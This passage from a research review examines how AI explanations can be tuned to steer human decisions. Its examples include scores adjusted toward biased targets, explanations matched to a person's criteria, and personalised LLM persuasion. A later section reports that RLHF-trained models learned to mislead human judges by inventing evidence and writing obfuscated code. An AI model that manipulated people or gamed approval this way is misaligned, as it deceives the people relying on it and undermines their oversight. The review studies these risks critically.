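1. It starts with random scores between −1 and 1.
2. The network predicts how likely a person is to give the target answer after seeing these scores.
3. The computer nudges every score in the direction that raises this probability.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times, or stops once the predicted probability passes about 90%.

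Li and Yin did this five times for each case and showed people the average. They also required the total of the scores to support the AI's answer, so that the explanation would not openly contradict the advice.

A hypothetical example shows how much freedom this leaves. The AI predicts that someone earns more than $50,000, and the explanation has only two scores, e for education and h for working hours. Suppose the network has learned that people respond three times as strongly to the education score:

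P(person answers "more") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3e + h − 1)))

| Scores shown | Education | Hours | Total | Predicted chance of "more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary explainer | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 48% |
| Adjusted towards "more" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 71% |
| Adjusted towards "less" | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 13% |

All three totals are positive, so all three explanations appear to support the AI, but the last is so weak that most people would reject the advice. If the target differs from the AI's answer, the method has to present a weak argument for the AI's answer.

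The procedure uses the AI model's answer and no other information about the model, so the finished scores don't describe how the model reached that answer.

### Biased targets and better ones

Another 1,189 people then took part in the tests, split into four groups for each task. Two groups saw ordinary scores from LIME or SHAP, one saw scores adjusted towards a biased target, and one saw scores adjusted towards a target meant to be more accurate. The toxicity group with the more accurate target had 46 people, and the other groups each had between 59 and 92.

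| Question | People whose decisions trained the network | Network's accuracy | People in the tests | AI's accuracy | Accuracy of the better target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | 78 | 74% | 310 | 73% | 76% |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 80 | 79% | 336 | 58% | 61% |
| Is this text biased? | 72 | 65% | 259 | 80% | 81% |
| Is this text toxic? | 42 | 76% | 284 | 86% | 86% |

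The biased targets were crude. For income, the target was "more" for every man and "less" for every woman. For reoffending, it was "yes" for every Black defendant and "no" for every white one. In the text tasks, the target was "biased" for Democratic texts and "unbiased" for Republican ones, and "toxic" for texts directed at white people and "not toxic" for those directed at Black people.

Li and Yin measured fairness as the gap between the two groups in how often people made each kind of mistake: false positives, such as predicting that a defendant will reoffend when they don't, and false negatives. With the adjusted scores, the gap in false positives grew significantly for income and reoffending, and the gap in false negatives grew significantly for biased texts. For toxic texts, the increase in the false positive gap was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). So the manipulation had a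 significant effect on three of the eight combinations of task and measure. Everyone saw the same AI answers to the same cases, so the explanations are the likely cause.

For the benign test, the target combined the AI's answer with the answer people would probably have given alone. In three of the four tasks, people who saw scores adjusted towards this target were significantly more accurate than people who saw LIME or SHAP scores. The exception was the task with toxic texts, where Li and Yin suggest there was little room for improvement because people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. The combined answer was also no more accurate than the AI's on this task.

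The combined answer was at most three percentage points more accurate than the AI's on any task. People judging alone were 55% accurate at spotting biased texts, compared with 80% for the AI. The adjusted scores could therefore have raised people's accuracy largely by leading them to follow the AI more often, without helping them judge when to trust it.

The researchers also recruited the benign group after the others, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised, although their analysis adjusted for differences such as age and education. No group saw the combined answer openly, or the AI's answer without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether adjusted explanations work better than simply giving people the better answer.

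The network could steer people's decisions without predicting them well. Both kinds of adjustment changed decisions about biased texts, the task on which the network was least accurate, predicting about two decisions in three. The training data for that task came from only 72 people, who made 1,080 decisions. Many organisations that give their staff AI advice must already have more records than this. Li and Yin conclude that such records need protection, because anyone who obtains them could build a similar network.

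### Whether people noticed

At the end, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness, transparency and four other qualities, including trust. The ratings of adjusted and ordinary explanations generally did not differ significantly, whether the adjustment's purpose was harmful or benign. The exception was toxic texts, where people trusted the AI less when shown the biased scores than when shown LIME's.

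The researchers describe this as a failure to detect anything wrong. That is a reasonable reading, but the test was indirect. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with, and the survey asked about usefulness, not whether someone had tampered with the scores. People who had been warned might have done better.

Ordinary scores can also look odd. The totals of the biased scores matched the AI's answers about as well as LIME's totals did, and less well than SHAP's, so someone used to LIME would have no obvious reason to be suspicious. This is a problem for the idea, central to Ardent, that people can recognise bad explanations, because they can do so only if good ones look reliably different.

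### Explanations moved towards a person's own criteria

Li and Yin modelled people in general, while Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tailored explanations to each of their 167 participants. Participants first made decisions without AI, which the researchers used to estimate the criteria each person relied on. In the main part of the study, participants gave an initial answer to each of 50 cases, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then made a final decision.

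The AI's answers never changed. The explanations highlighted a mixture of the AI's criteria and the person's:

criteria shown = α × person's criteria + (1 − α) × AI's criteria

At α = 0, the explanation reflects the AI's criteria, and at α = 1, it reflects only the person's. Each participant saw ten cases at each of five levels, in random order. Suppose an AI bases a prediction about income mainly on education, while the person looks mainly at working hours. With made-up weights, the explanation would change like this:

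| Alignment (α) | Education | Working hours | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 47.5% | 40% | 12.5% |
| 0.75 | 22.5% | 60% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 70% | 20% |

By α = 0.75, the person would mistakenly think that the AI had reasoned much as they do, yet see that it reached a different answer. If the AI had reasoned that way, its disagreement would be a good reason to reconsider.

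People agreed with the AI significantly more often at α = 0.75 and above, both when they predicted incomes and when they predicted whether someone would want a second date. Agreement also rose at α = 0.25, but only in the second-date task. The presentation mentions no significant rise at 0.5, so the result at 0.25 could be partly chance.

When people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, alignment did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI, but they reported more trust and satisfaction, especially at α = 0.75 and above. A system that learned from ratings would therefore have counted the aligned explanations as a success, even without a significant change in people's decisions. Yang and colleagues warn that this trust could lead people to over-rely on the AI without realizing it. The experiment was too short to test this.

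Li and Yin did shift decisions about reoffending. Their method may have been more powerful because it searched for scores that would produce a decision, whereas matching someone's criteria affects the decision only indirectly. Their participants also saw the advice before answering, so they had no first answer to stick to.

Neither the abstract nor the conference slides of Yang and colleagues report accuracy, and the slides list agreement as the only objective measure. This is a pity, because the income and reoffending tasks have correct answers. The rise in agreement shows that explanations resembling a person's own reasoning are more convincing, but not whether they are more useful.

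According to the abstract, alignment also made participants "more uniformly susceptible", meaning that people differed less in how easily the explanations influenced them. This may matter more in an organisation than for one person. Two doctors who check the same recommendation provide some protection against errors as long as different explanations convince them. A system that finds the explanation that convinces each doctor could remove that protection, even though both doctors still check the recommendation.

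### What people thought when they found out

After the task, the researchers told people about the adjustment and asked what they thought of it. For high-stakes decisions, 71.8% disagreed with adjusting explanations in this way, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. People were more willing to accept the practice for subjective decisions such as dating, but they still expected to be told about it.

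So people who don't mind an adjustment in principle may still object to a hidden one. Yang and colleagues point out that people accepting a practice doesn't make it safe. The dating task, where people found adjustment more acceptable, was also one of the two tasks where it changed their decisions.

### Comparing the AI's choice with a likely human choice

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) used a model of human reasoning to teach decision-making skills in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They argue that someone surprised by a recommendation usually wants to know why it is better than the option they had in mind. Ordinary explanations list everything in favour of the AI's choice and leave the person to work out how it compares with their own.

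Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who likes group and indoor activities. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her and that the AI suggested pilates. According to the explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

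To predict which exercises a person would choose, the researchers first asked online workers to choose exercises without help. They then fitted weights for intensity, goals and preferences so that the chosen exercises would rank above the others. They used the same method to learn an expert's weights from the choices of a kinesiologist, a specialist in human movement.

A simplified calculation for Natalie shows how the two sets of weights lead to an explanation. Suppose pilates scores 0.5 for muscle and 1 for flexibility, and resistance training scores 1 and 0. If the online workers' weights are 3 for muscle and 1 for flexibility, resistance training has the higher total, 3 to 2.5. If the expert's weights are 1 and 2, pilates has the higher total, 2.5 to 1. The system compares the exercises feature by feature under the expert's weights to find which points to explain. Pilates is ahead by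 2 on flexibility and behind by 0.5 on muscle, so the explanation covers these two points and omits any feature on which the exercises are equal. GPT-4 then put the comparison into sentences and added simple facts about the exercises.

As in Li and Yin's study, this was a single model of the average person. It didn't adapt to whoever was using the system.

The analysis included 628 people, who each answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of the forms of help below, then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14 questions. The figures for later accuracy account for how well people did on the first five.

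| Help on the 14 questions | Later accuracy without help | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with a predicted human choice than from ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five, but the training was short. Buçinca and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so it isn't clear how long the benefit lasts.

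While people had the AI's help, their accuracy was 56% with the predicted contrast and 58% with ordinary explanations, which is not a significant difference. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.39 standard deviations to a gain of 0.10. The result supports the claim that people learned more with little or no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss.

The evidence that the model of human reasoning caused the improvement is weaker. The predicted choice beat a random one by 6 percentage points, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The researchers suggest that even a random exercise was often a sensible alternative, and that the model would matter more in medicine, where a random treatment could be absurd.

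The last row of the table offers some evidence on whether personalising would help further. People who received a contrast with their own answer did not learn more than those who received a contrast with the average choice, even though a person's own answer is the best possible prediction of what they would choose. But the first group, unlike the second, saw the explanation after they had answered. They also reported feeling less competent and less free to choose, perhaps because the system seemed to be correcting them. Buçinca and colleagues expect personal predictions to be more effective, because the online workers' choices varied widely. A fair test would predict each person's choice before they answered.

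People didn't seem to know how much they had learned. How much they learned was not correlated with how competent they felt, and had a very weak negative correlation with how much they enjoyed the task (r = −0.09). A system that chose explanations by asking people which ones taught them most would probably get little useful information from their answers.

Contrastive explanations also didn't protect people from wrong advice. On the four questions where the AI was wrong, people who had its help answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who didn't. The study's design made these questions especially hard, because the AI's wrong answer was the mistake people were most likely to make, and the explanation compared it with another wrong answer. People might find it easier to catch a model's mistakes when those mistakes are less like their own.

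### Faithfulness, goals and disclosure

The three experiments differ in how faithful their explanations were, whose goal the explanations served and what people knew about them.

| | Li and Yin | Yang and colleagues | Buçinca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of | People in general | Each participant | People in general |
| Source of the content | Random scores, adjusted to produce a decision | A mixture of the AI's criteria and the person's | Differences between two options under an expert's weights |
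| Goal | Whatever target someone sets | To measure the effect of agreeing with the person | To teach the person |
| What people knew during the task | Nothing about the adjustment | Nothing about the adjustment | That the alternative was the choice of "many people" |

An explanation can be tailored to teach a listener and still be faithful, if the model of the listener only decides which true reasons to mention. When the AI was right in the exercise task, both its choice and the comparison came from the expert's weights. The system left out points on which the two exercises were equal, but the points it included were real reasons for the choice.

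Even in this experiment, the explanations did not always reflect how the suggestions were chosen. When the AI was wrong, its suggestion came from the model of lay choices, but the method still took the reasons for it from the expert's weights. The statements about exercise were true but unrelated to how the suggestion was produced. In the group with random alternatives, the screen still showed the claim that many people would choose the alternative, although the computer had picked it by chance. These were reasonable choices for an experiment, but in a product, the claim about "many people" would be a false statement that might well influence someone.

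Unfaithful explanations mislead people who know something the AI doesn't, and average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a loan officer notices that the income on an application is out of date, and the AI's advice depends mainly on income. With a faithful explanation, the officer would know to distrust the advice. If the system instead emphasizes job history because this officer finds it convincing, they may conclude that the old income figure hardly matters. Experiments rarely include such private knowledge, since participants and the AI usually see the same information, but in real work it is one of the main reasons to involve a person.

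### The case for benign adjustment

A nudge is a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding any option. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in 2008, with examples such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Adjusting an explanation to improve people's decisions is also a nudge.

Guo and colleagues hold that explanations are valuable insofar as they improve the expected quality of a person's decisions. By that standard, Li and Yin's invented scores were better explanations than LIME's and SHAP's in three of four tasks. Faithfulness alone also doesn't protect people from a model's mistakes. In the bird experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, examples that matched the model's wrong answer misled even experts.

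Supporters can also argue that every explanation influences people, however it is presented, so a designer might as well choose one that influences them for the better. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) reports that the tone of an AI's explanation could change people's decisions in some settings. In *The explanation makes sense*, nobody designed the explanations to push readers towards a conclusion, but participants became more confident even when the AI's label differed from the reference label.

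A designer who has a better answer can show it, however. In Li and Yin's income task, the combined answer was right 76% of the time and the AI's answer 73% of the time. The system could have displayed both and stated how accurate each had been. Instead, it displayed the AI's answer and, where the two differed, was designed to make the argument for that answer unconvincing. This is an indirect way to warn people that the AI's answer may be wrong. The irrelevant reasons in the driving simulator served a similar purpose, but participants there knew that such reasons were a warning.

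Showing the answer openly might work less well than adjusting the scores, because some people ignore good advice. That would be the best argument for adjustment, and Li and Yin's experiment could have tested it by adding a group that was shown the answer. But the target was still wrong in 24% of the income cases. In those cases the system used the most persuasive scores it could find to steer people toward the wrong answer, and a person who could have caught the mistake had no accurate account of the AI's reasoning to check.

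Faithful explanations are more acceptable than invented ones, even though all explanations influence people. Someone can test a faithful explanation against what they know and may find a reason to reject the advice, which they can't usefully do with an invented one.

### The objection from autonomy

A person who makes the final decision is supposed to do so for their own reasons. If a system selects the decision first and then constructs reasons to persuade the person to make it, the person still makes the final choice, but the judgement behind it is largely the designer's. This weakens both main arguments for leaving the decision to a person. They can't act as a check on the system if it is influencing their judgement, and it is unfair to hold them responsible for a decision that someone else led them to make.

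This objection applies even when the designer means well. Li and Yin used the same network and procedure for their harmful and benign tests and changed only the target. Participants rated the explanations about the same in both cases. A person who receives such explanations at work would have to trust whoever sets the target, without knowing that a target exists. With language models, the problem could extend from a row of scores to an entire conversation.

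Thaler and Sunstein proposed that designers of nudges should be willing to defend them in public. Judging by Yang and colleagues' survey, secretly adjusting explanations for high-stakes decisions would fail this test.

The best reply is that people can agree to be influenced. Someone who hides their phone while they work restricts their own choices for a purpose they endorse, and a doctor who knows they tend to dismiss good advice might want a more persuasive system. Influence can also leave people more independent. Participants who saw a predicted human choice were better at deciding alone afterwards. They also felt freer to choose than those who saw ordinary explanations, and about as free as people who had no AI.

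Feeling free is weak evidence that a system has strengthened someone's judgement. People who saw a random alternative felt just as free, even though the statement about what many people would choose had no basis. How well someone later performs without the system is better evidence.

Consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to. Participants in the experiments by Li and Yin and by Yang and colleagues learned about the adjustment only after the task, so neither experiment shows whether adjusted explanations still work on people who expect them. If disclosure removes the effect, the benefit depends on deception and the reply that appeals to consent fails. If the effect remains, a system could offer adjustment as a setting and keep the unadjusted explanation one click away. Researchers could test this by repeating either experiment and telling half the participants about the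 adjustment at the start.

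## Language-model advice written for one person

Ardent chooses among five explainers, and Li and Yin's method adjusts a row of scores, but a language model can write a new argument for each user, mention their job or savings, and answer their objections. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) point to a ChatGPT feature, added in June 2026, that lets people connect their financial accounts and save personal details for later advice. They tested whether such details change people's decisions when the recommendation stays the same.

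### The same recommendation with a personal argument

The participants were 240 American adults with some stock market experience. They ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4, and then ranked the companies again. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with market data, an argument for buying its shares and an argument against.

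The researchers varied two things separately, which gave four groups of 60 people:

- With personal style, the model adapted its tone, punctuation, hedging and length of reply to the participant's answers on a personality questionnaire.
- With personal context, it tied every reply to at least one fact about the participant's life, such as their age, job, income or household, and drew on their values.

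One group got both and one got neither. In all four groups, the model used the same evidence, followed the same six stages of argument, and defended a ranking that the computer had assigned in advance. The computer rotated through all six possible rankings, regardless of what the participant thought.

Each column of the table covers 120 people. Everyone appears once under context and once under style.

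| | No personal context | Personal context | No personal style | Personal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Average movement towards the model's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Felt influenced by the model (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
| Thought the model's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.35 |

The researchers measured movement by adding up how many places each company was from its position in the model's ranking, before and after the conversation, and comparing the totals. If the model's ranking is A, B, C, someone who starts with B, A, C and then adopts the model's ranking has moved by 2. The extra 0.5 with personal context therefore equals one more swap of neighbouring companies for every four people. Personal context about doubled the odds of a larger movement towards the model's ranking (odds ratio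 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

Personal context made no detectable difference to how people rated the model's correctness, intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness or quality, or to whether they would use it again. For likeability, the data were too noisy to rule out a modest drop. A company that tracked only satisfaction would probably see no difference between the versions with and without personal context. Participants noticed the tailoring and said that the model had influenced them more, but the tailoring still swayed them.

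The effect didn't appear on every measure of what people wanted. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company, and the gap in ratings between the model's first and last choices grew by 27 or 28 points whether or not the model used personal context. Participants had no money at stake.

Personal style had no reliable effect on decisions. The 12.5-point difference in how many people changed their ranking was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The personal style was much harder to notice than the personal facts, so a stronger version might have more effect. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, tone influenced people's opinions on controversial topics whatever their age or personality, but its effect on film recommendations and predictions of reoffending depended on the reader.

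### Influence without a right answer

The stock task had no correct ranking. Rahman and colleagues chose companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order, and participants' first rankings included all six possible orders. The experiment therefore measured how much the advice influenced participants' rankings, but it can't show whether the advice made them more accurate.

The random assignment also makes this a clear case of steering. The participant's age had no effect on the recommendation and was used only to argue for it, whereas a good financial adviser might recommend different shares to a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old. The same 60-year-old could have heard that her age was a reason to put company A first or, if the computer had assigned another ranking, a reason to put it last.

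Doubting the model's advice did little to protect people from its influence. Participants whose initial rankings differed more from the model's rated its advice as less correct, yet they moved further towards its ranking, partly because they had more room to move. Personal context made the advice more persuasive, but even with neither kind of personalisation, 26.7% of participants changed their ranking after the conversation.

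### Following the model away from the reference label

The news study in *The explanation makes sense* used a task with something closer to a right answer. Its 124 participants each read three short extracts about one story, from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing publisher, without seeing the publishers' names. They classified each extract, saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation, and classified it again. Half got a one-sentence explanation and half got three bullet points, neither tailored to the reader.

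The reference label for each extract was the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to the extract's publisher. This convention can mislabel an extract, since a left-wing paper can print a neutral paragraph. Two trained researchers, who labelled the extracts independently, matched the reference labels 90% and 82% of the time.

Participants matched the reference label in 47% of cases at first, and the model in 49%. The table sorts the 51 changed answers by direction.

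| Change after seeing the model's label and explanation | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| To the reference label | 5 | 14 |
| Away from the reference label | 5 | 14 |
| Between two other labels | 4 | 9 |

In both groups the gains and losses cancelled exactly, so participants still matched the reference label 47% of the time. The additional changes after detailed explanations did not improve accuracy overall. The accuracy formula predicts roughly this result when an adviser is about as accurate as the person and its explanations don't help the person tell good advice from bad.

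The overall figure combines a rise and a fall. Participants' agreement with the reference label rose from 68% to 76% when the model agreed with the label, but fell from 26% to 18% when the model disagreed with it. Participants also agreed more with one another afterwards (from 0.18 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their final answers were less useful as independent checks.

The comparison of brief and detailed explanations is flawed because the model produced them in separate runs and labelled 8 of the 60 extracts differently across the runs. Leaving out those extracts didn't remove the difference between the two kinds of explanation.

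### Confidence without accuracy

In the news study, participants' confidence rose by about the same amount whether or not the model's answer matched the reference label. Detailed explanations didn't raise confidence detectably more than brief ones.

Explanations can also give people too much confidence in the model itself. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they read its explanations. In a small experiment from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

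Deliberate persuasion seems to add little to this. In the main experiment of *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, GPT-4o wrote its explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers had predicted that the more persuasive styles would lower accuracy, but the 320 participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between styles. However, exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

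### When approval becomes the training signal

In all these experiments, the researchers told a finished model how to write. Developers can also train a model on people's reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. When people compare answers in pairs, the reward model usually uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

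Approval is a good signal only if the judges can recognise a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right half the time, and judges approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. The table compares two ways training could change this rate.

| What the model learns | Approval if judges can't check quotations | Approval if judges can check them |
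|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60% | 60% |
| To be right 70% of the time | 68% | 68% |
| To support wrong answers with invented quotations | 75% | 50% |

The last row assumes that judges approve 70% of wrong answers with invented quotations when they can't check the quotations, and 20% when they can. Training on approval favours inventing quotations if judges can't check them, and accuracy if they can.

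Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that something like the first case happens in practice. They trained two small models, both now long out of date. One answered questions about long stories and gave arguments for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. The other wrote short programs, which 10 students had ten minutes to check. The students could write and run their own tests. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgements of arguments about such stories.

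| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' own accuracy. Afterward, the model that answered questions about stories invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the simple tests people thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

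### What the re-examination found

Researchers often cited this experiment as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in its code. The training program cut the stories so short that the model didn't have enough text to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good.

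The critics re-ran the story task with the general reward, giving both models the full text. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. Missing text was only part of the cause. When the critics cut the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its reward no longer rose while its accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or re-run the programming task, where the program also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

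In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, the original team replies that such cuts are common in training software. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

The critics have the better case about ordinary training, since a competent developer would try to give both models the text they need. The paper also never mentioned withholding the story. But many people who ask for advice are in the situation the reply describes. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction hasn't read the medical literature, so their thumbs-up is like the score of a reward model that hasn't seen the story. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in commercial systems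 that learned from users' feedback rather than paid annotators' judgements.

### How far the parallel with Ardent goes

Ardent also learns from acceptance, so if people can't tell when the model is wrong, both methods reward whatever persuades them.

Ardent and RLHF differ in what they can change. Ardent can't make a heat map highlight different pixels or invent a training picture of a frog. If every explainer makes a wrong answer look wrong, Ardent has nothing convincing to show. RLHF changes what a language model writes, so a model that finds no convincing evidence can learn to make some up. Chan and colleagues rely on a rule against arbitrary arguments to prevent manipulation, but RLHF has no equivalent unless the reward model can detect false claims.

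Ardent is more personal than the models in Wen's experiment, which learned to satisfy one reward for everybody. In the stock experiment, a few facts about the user and an instruction to mention them were enough to produce personal persuasion, which suggests that developers don't need to combine the methods.

### Training on correct decisions

Developers can also train a model by rewarding explanations that lead people to the right answer. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a task that people find very hard, telling whether a person or an AI wrote a short online post. The explanations listed two to six features to look for, such as "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", without giving a verdict.

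The method has three stages:

1. Volunteers judged posts with explanations from several language models. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people, who were right 51.3% of the time.
2. A set of small neural networks learned to predict, from a post and its explanation, how likely people were to answer "human" or "AI".
3. The language model Qwen 3.6 wrote eight explanations for each new post, and training favoured those with a high predicted chance of a correct decision.

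The reward is the logarithm of that predicted chance, q, with small penalties for length and for drifting far from the original model. The logarithm gives most weight to cases where people usually go wrong. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.69, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.25. The networks' predictions were rough. They identified the more helpful of two explanations of the same post about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

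The researchers then randomly assigned 1,277 new participants to one of seven conditions. Estimated accuracy was 50.2% with no explanation and 63.8% with the new explanations (95% confidence interval 62.2% to 65.3%). With the other five kinds of explanation, it was between 51.2% and 55.2%. One of those five kinds came from the same language model after RLHF on 18,891 pairwise comparisons, in which people chose the explanation they preferred.

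This is an unusually direct comparison of preference and correctness as feedback signals, because both versions started from the same model and did the same task. People were more than 8 percentage points less accurate with the version trained on preferences than with the version trained on correct decisions. They weren't clearly less accurate than with no explanation, so the result doesn't support the stronger claim that preference training harms judgement.

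Simulated people were a poor substitute for real ones. In another condition, the researchers replaced the volunteers' decisions with ones Qwen made while playing a participant, and people using the resulting explanations reached 55.2% accuracy. Qwen was right 76.4% of the time in that role. Because it could already recognise AI writing, its decisions revealed little about what would help someone who couldn't.

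The method also worked on a second task, guessing the party of a speaker in the US Congress from a short speech. Accuracy was 61.7% with the new explanations, 51.2% with explanations from a carefully prompted but untrained model, and 50.7% with none.

It is less clear that people learned to judge the texts for themselves. When an AI had written the post, 81.4% of the new explanations pointed to features associated with AI writing, compared with fewer than 40% for every other kind of explanation. Participants may therefore have inferred the model's opinion from its hints. No group was shown that opinion directly, and doing so might have helped participants more, because Qwen was far more accurate than they were. Researchers could compare how often people resisted hints that pointed the wrong way, to see whether their own judgement had improved or they had become better at knowing when to trust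 the model.

Shu and colleagues also fitted the explanations to a population, so the same text could help everyone who judged a given post in the same condition. A personal version would have to predict how one reader responds, but the volunteers in the first stage made an average of only 8.7 decisions each. A developer could add facts about the reader, as the stock experiment did, and keep the reward for correct decisions. To test this version, participants would need to do a task with known answers, and some would need to receive explanations written for somebody else.
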